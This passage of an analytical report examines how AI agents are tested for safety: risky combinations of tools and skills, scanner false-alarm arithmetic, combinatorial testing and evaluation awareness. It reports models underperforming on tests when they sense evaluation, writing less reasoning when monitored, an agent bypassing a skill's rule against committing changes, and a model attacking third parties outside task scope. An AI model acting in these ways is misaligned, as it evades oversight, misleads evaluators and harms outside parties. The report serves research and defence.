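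The capabilities that make up a dangerous combination can be common even when few servers have all of them. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) covers 1,360 MCP servers, the programs that supply tools to agents. It found 121 with a tool that takes in outside content, 149 with one that reaches private data and 89 with one that sends data out. Only two servers had all three. Yet picking one server of each kind gives up to 1.6 million possible trios, and a check based on capabilities would flag them all.

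Each method also misses some dangers. SkillReact checks only pairs of skills, and only for ten patterns, none of which covers a skill that chooses files for another to delete. Gandhi and colleagues had no list of the dangerous combinations in their collection, so they could not measure how many their scanner missed, for instance because a script computed a file name at run time. Their count of two is therefore a minimum.

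Some connections also exist only during certain tasks. Xie and colleagues give the example of a skill that indexes files and another that writes reports. The two are independent until a task uses the file names as material for a report. There is no single right answer to whether a static count should include such a pair.

### From a benchmark to false alarms in the field

Nearly 99% of the flags that Gandhi and colleagues' composite analysis raised on its benchmark were right. But about half of the benchmark's sets were dangerous, and precision depends strongly on that share. If *p* is the share of sets that are dangerous, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

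precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With the benchmark's recall of 99.6% and false positive rate of 1.4%, scanning 100,000 sets would give:

| Share of sets that are dangerous | Dangerous sets flagged | Safe sets flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, about the benchmark's share | 49,775 | 685 | 99% |
| 4% | 3,982 | 1,315 | 75% |
| 1% | 996 | 1,356 | 42% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1,368 | 7% |
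| 0.01% | 10 | 1,370 | 0.7% |

The scanner is equally good in every row. If one set in a thousand is dangerous, though, 93% of its warnings are false.

The 1.4% false-alarm rate may not hold for ordinary skills either. It was measured on 657 safe sets: 547 were controls supplied with the benchmark, 100 combined skills from unrelated risky cases, and only ten were pairs of ordinary benign skills. Even if the scanner correctly cleared all ten pairs, that would be weak evidence of a low rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged a quarter of such pairs would still clear all ten about 6% of the time.

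A scanner is also more likely to raise a false alarm on a larger set. If each pair of skills had an independent 1.4% chance of being falsely flagged, 46% of safe ten-skill sets would get at least one false alarm.

The false-alarm rate on the skills in the field test was evidently much lower than 1.4% per pair. At that rate, the 1.26 million pairs would have produced about 17,000 false findings, far more than three analysts could plausibly have reviewed. But Gandhi and colleagues do not report how many composite findings the analysts rejected, so nobody can calculate the precision in the field.

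### The missing data

Running both kinds of analysis on sets that people really have would narrow the range considerably. The closest to a suitable collection comes from *One Skill Too Many* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which used public repositories to reconstruct 5,106 lists of skills that Claude Code would load together. Of these lists, 4,342 have at least two skills. A larger survey could use *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026), which collected 3.8 million skill files from 282,200 repositories and recorded each file's location.

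However, public repositories rarely show which skills and plugins people install on their personal agents, where unrelated skills are most likely to be combined. A survey would have to collect those sets, along with the agents' permissions, from consenting owners. At least two people would then need to judge the flagged combinations independently, without first seeing a model's verdict, and publish both the confirmed and the rejected flags.

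Yan and colleagues' own results suggest that such a survey should look for more than leaks. They studied skills that do the same job, and estimate that nearly one in four installed skills appears in the same list as another that does its job. In one run, a project's skill for saving progress notes prohibited any change to the project's version history, but the agent used a similar skill instead and committed the work. Across three Claude models, adding a similar skill reduced use of the original by 20 percentage points, with no drop in the share of tasks completed. The owner can lose a safety rule even when both skills are harmless, and no capability pattern would flag the pair.

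Incident data would show how often dangerous combinations do damage only if someone also counted the agents that had no incident. When none of *n* agents has a leak in a month, the 95% upper limit on the monthly rate is about 3/*n*. Showing that fewer than one agent in 10,000 leaks each month would therefore require monitoring about 30,000 agents for a month without finding a leak.

Owners would also have to notice the harm. In the 113 runs where a similar skill replaced the original, about 1% of the agent's final replies named the skill it had used. An owner who read only those replies would have had almost nothing to report. To help answer this question, an incident record needs to list the installed skills, the model, the permissions, the instruction files and the task. An agent program could save most of this automatically.

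## Do test results carry over to configurations that were not tested?

A behavioural test protects owners only if its result holds for the agents they run. Suppose a registry tests a skill with the default personality file, one model and a handful of tasks, and the agent does nothing harmful. The people who install the skill will have different files, models and tasks. If harm depends on only a few settings, a small number of well-chosen tests can cover nearly all of these people. But if harm depends on the exact wording of everything the model reads, the result applies only to the configuration tested, which perhaps no owner uses.

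Nobody can test every configuration. An agent with eight text files, each in one of three versions, has 3⁸ = 6,561 configurations. Adding ten optional skills multiplies that by 1,024, to about 6.7 million. With one model, one task and one run per configuration, at two and a half minutes per run (roughly SkillDetonate's pace), one machine would need 11 days to test the 6,561 configurations and 32 years to test the 6.7 million.

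### Covering every pair of settings

Engineers who test ordinary software have the same problem. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) describe a device with 20 inputs, each with ten possible values, which makes 10²⁰ combinations. Most budgets cover only a few hundred tests, so engineers usually use combinatorial testing. The tester picks a number *t* and makes a list of tests, called a covering array, in which every combination of values for any *t* settings occurs at least once.

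Take *t* = 2 and an agent with three settings that have two values each. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Soul file | What starts a run | Uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cautious | A request | Need approval |
| 2 | Cautious | A schedule | Need no approval |
| 3 | Bold | A request | Need no approval |
| 4 | Bold | A schedule | Need approval |

Every pair of values occurs in some row, but no row combines a bold soul file, a schedule and no approvals, which is roughly how MJ Rathbun ran. To include that combination, the tester has to cover every triple of values, which with only three settings means running all eight combinations.

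The saving is much larger with more settings. Eight files with three versions each can be combined in 6,561 ways, but 15 tests can cover all 252 pairs of versions, and covering all 1,512 triples takes at most 81 tests.

Whether such a list is good enough depends on how many settings it takes to cause a failure. Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, studied this in real software between 1999 and 2004. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two settings caused most failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. For a web server, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that a single value, such as an overlong file name, triggered about 40% of failures. Pairs triggered another 30%, and three or fewer values accounted for almost 90%. A NIST bulletin (2016) reports that no one had yet found a failure that involved more than six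 settings.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo argue that if no failure needs more than *t* settings, and each setting has a small set of values, testing every combination of *t* values is effectively as good as testing everything. But NIST doesn't promise that the method finds every defect, and its early summary, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, describes the data as "certainly not conclusive".

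### Why a language model may break the rule

The rule is plausible for ordinary programs because a program checks its settings at particular points in its code. In NIST's example, a fault appears when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2, whatever the other settings are. A language model reads all its settings as one text, so a harmful action might depend on one strongly worded sentence or on the combined tone of forty mild ones. The amount of text may matter too, since *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes how accumulating context can dilute an agent's decisions.

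Nobody appears to have measured how many settings harmful agent behaviour usually needs. The closest evidence is that CONTRA's successful configurations differed from a fresh installation in at most five files. This fits the rule only loosely, because one edited file can contain several new instructions, and the harm may also have depended on default text that the search left unchanged. Such figures are also missing for security settings, so *Better Safe Than Sorry! Automated Identification of Functionality-Breaking Security-Configuration Rules* (2023) uses those from software testing and calls this a strong assumption.

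Free text is also hard to cover with tests. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) explains that a tester must first reduce each continuous setting to a finite set of values. That is easy for a file-size limit, but a soul file can be worded in endless ways, so testing three versions doesn't cover a fourth that the owner writes later.

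Agents also behave differently from one run to the next. If a dangerous pair of settings leads to harm in one run out of ten, a single test of that pair will miss the harm 90% of the time. A tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, so the list of 15 tests would require 435 runs.

### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose a tester runs an agent 300 times, independently, and sees no harm. If each run has probability *p* of causing harm, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. So the tester can rule out rates above 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. On OpenClaw's default half-hourly schedule, an agent runs 48 times a day, so a rate just under 1% would mean harm about once every two days.

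The limit applies only to the configurations and kinds of task that the tester sampled. If all 300 runs used one configuration and one kind of task, they provide no statistical limit for any other. A tester who wants to know about owners in general has to draw a fresh configuration for each run from those that people use.

Even then, the result is an average. An average rate of 1% could mean that every owner's agent does harm in one run out of a hundred, or that one owner in a hundred has an agent that does harm every time and the other agents never do. These situations call for very different responses, and running 300 different agents once each cannot show which one is the case.

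### Small averages and large exceptions

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much safety scores change when the same model runs in different software. The study, revised in October 2026, covers the February versions of six models and 60,112 scored evaluations. Its four benchmarks test whether a model shows social bias, accepts popular misconceptions, refuses the right requests, and agrees with whatever opinion the user has expressed (sycophancy).

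Each model answered the questions directly and in three scaffolds, another word for harnesses:

- **ReAct:** the model can alternate between reasoning and tool calls, using a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad.
- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the results.

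Averaged over models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered this by 0.8 points, within the margin of 2 points that Gringras had set in advance for treating a difference as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
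|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | No data |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |
| All models | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 | +0.4 |

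The last four columns give changes in percentage points from direct use. Gemini's figures cover only three benchmarks.

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce appears harmless on average, with a change of +0.4 points. But Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% safe answers to 32.2%, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Someone who chose Opus over Llama for its better overall score would have seen its lead on these questions shrink from 38 points in direct use to about 2 under map-reduce.

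The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Scaffolds can still affect safety even when their share is this small. Each answer is scored only as safe or unsafe, so differences between individual questions make up most of the variation, and even a scaffold that adds one unsafe answer in 14 explains very little of it. Effects in opposite directions also cancel out. When Gringras compared answers to the same question with and without a scaffold, 14.8% had changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse, though some would probably have changed if the test had just been repeated.

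Part of the map-reduce loss arose because most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. Half of the questions that Gringras traced included options, but only 8 of the 423 parts the model had to answer did. Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. Agent software can lose information similarly, for instance when it gives a sub-agent only some of the owner's files.

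The wording of an instruction could matter more than the number of steps. In a follow-up with 300 questions about social bias, Gringras kept the number of model calls fixed and made the instructions for reviewing an answer stricter in stages. The mildest version changed accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. The strictest, which pressed the model to look for bias, lowered accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Models increasingly wrongly answered that the passage didn't settle the question. An owner who adds a well-meant warning to an instruction file may similarly lower accuracy without noticing.

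*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) also found small average differences. It tested six models as tool-using agents in three common software frameworks, and each model's overall score varied by at most 2 to 3 points across frameworks. A test in one framework is therefore often a fair guide to the average result in another, which is useful to a developer choosing a model for thousands of customers. It is less reliable for an individual owner, whose particular setup may differ greatly from the average. In the study of scientific agents, one harness raised GPT-5.2's compliance with harmful requests from 2% to 72%.

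Gringras measured answers, not harmful actions. The ReAct agent could not delete or send anything, and it called a tool in only about a quarter of its runs, so its near-zero average effect is poor evidence of what happens when a model has a command line and a mailbox. Gringras recommends testing the intended model, prompt and scaffold together, and testing them again when the scaffold or its review instructions change.

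### Configurations that change after the test

Personal agents change much more often than that advice seems to anticipate. An agent that adds one note a day to its memory file has a new configuration every day. CONTRA started each search from a fresh installation, so its results describe agents with little history. A year of notes could make an agent safer if they record its mistakes, or more dangerous if they record that its owner dislikes being consulted.

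Skills change too. If an owner has ten skills and each is updated every two months, one of them will change about every six days. A tester who uses covering arrays also has to generate a new array whenever a setting is added or removed.

Developers are replacing their models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on its successor, 75 days later. If a program always selects the newest model, its owner could have relied on a thorough test of GPT-6 Astra for less than eleven weeks.

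Testers can also be wrong about what they tested. Gringras had to discard 2,000 results because Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them instead of Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI corrected the scores for a health benchmark in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Since professional testers make such mistakes, an owner who relies on memory should not be too confident that last month's test used the same set-up.

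### Tests that the model can recognise

Tests also differ from real use in ways unrelated to the agent's files. Nöther and colleagues used simulated tools. Real tools would not have been safe even with the agent isolated in a container, because the websites and people it contacts are outside the container. Anthropic's false police tip, which came from a test on the live internet, shows this risk. Testers must therefore choose between simulated tools, which may behave unrealistically, and real ones, which can cause harm.

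A model may behave differently if it notices the difference between a test and real use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to passages from the new system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. He also suspects that the new model, consciously or not, underperformed on some tests of dangerous biological knowledge because it sensed that it was being evaluated.

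A common concern is that a model behaves better when its situation looks like a graded test, so a pass overstates its safety. For accidental harm, a test could instead overstate the risk, because a model may delete a folder more readily when nothing in its situation looks real. Anthropic's interpretation of the police tip, that Claude was only producing example content, suggests that something similar happened on a real website.

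Testers look for evaluation awareness partly by reading the model's written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* (2026) describes an OpenAI test of how often models follow instructions to change what they write in their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra did so 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. Astra sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that someone was monitoring its reasoning. In some successful simulated attacks, it wrote no reasoning and only called tools. In such a run, a judge like CONTRA's, which reads both the agent's reasoning and its actions, could assess only the actions.

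### Ways to make a test last longer

Supporters of behavioural testing can accept all of this and still argue that tests are worth repeating. An owner's program could start a new test whenever a skill or the model changes, but the time this takes limits how thorough the test can be. At two and a half minutes each, 300 runs take 12.5 hours. Running only 30 takes 75 minutes, but can rule out only rates of harmful behaviour above about 10%. A sensible compromise might be to use the long test for a new model and the short one for an updated skill, though neither is practical every time a line is added to the memory file.

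Owners can also limit changes to the configuration by fixing the version of each skill and making the soul and agents files read-only. If they store a hash of every file along with the name of the model, they can check whether last month's test still applies. A record like this would have let someone rerun MJ Rathbun's configuration after the attack on Shambaugh. But fixing versions also delays security updates, and providers eventually retire old models. Memory is the hardest part to freeze, because an agent that can't write notes can't learn from its mistakes.

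Another option is to test the configurations that most people use, such as OpenClaw's default files with the most popular skills. Finding one fault there could protect thousands of owners. However, this does little for owners with unusual set-ups, who are also the least likely to hear about a fault from someone else.

Drawing tests from real use is the most promising solution, because the sample will include combinations that no tester would have thought of. OpenAI did this before releasing GPT-6 Astra, using a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a type of harm never occurred in a sample of that size, the 95% upper limit on its rate would be about one in 18,000 tasks. That limit would apply only to tasks like those of OpenAI's staff, few of which presumably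 involve a household assistant with access to a loudspeaker and the family calendar.

A model can also behave better on average but worse in a particular situation. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks with a defined scope and recorded whether it attacked third parties outside that scope. Financial Express reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Sol had twice as many flags as Astra in OpenAI's simulation. The rate fell substantially when the instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope.

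OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. An owner still depends on limits and monitoring while the agent runs in untested settings.
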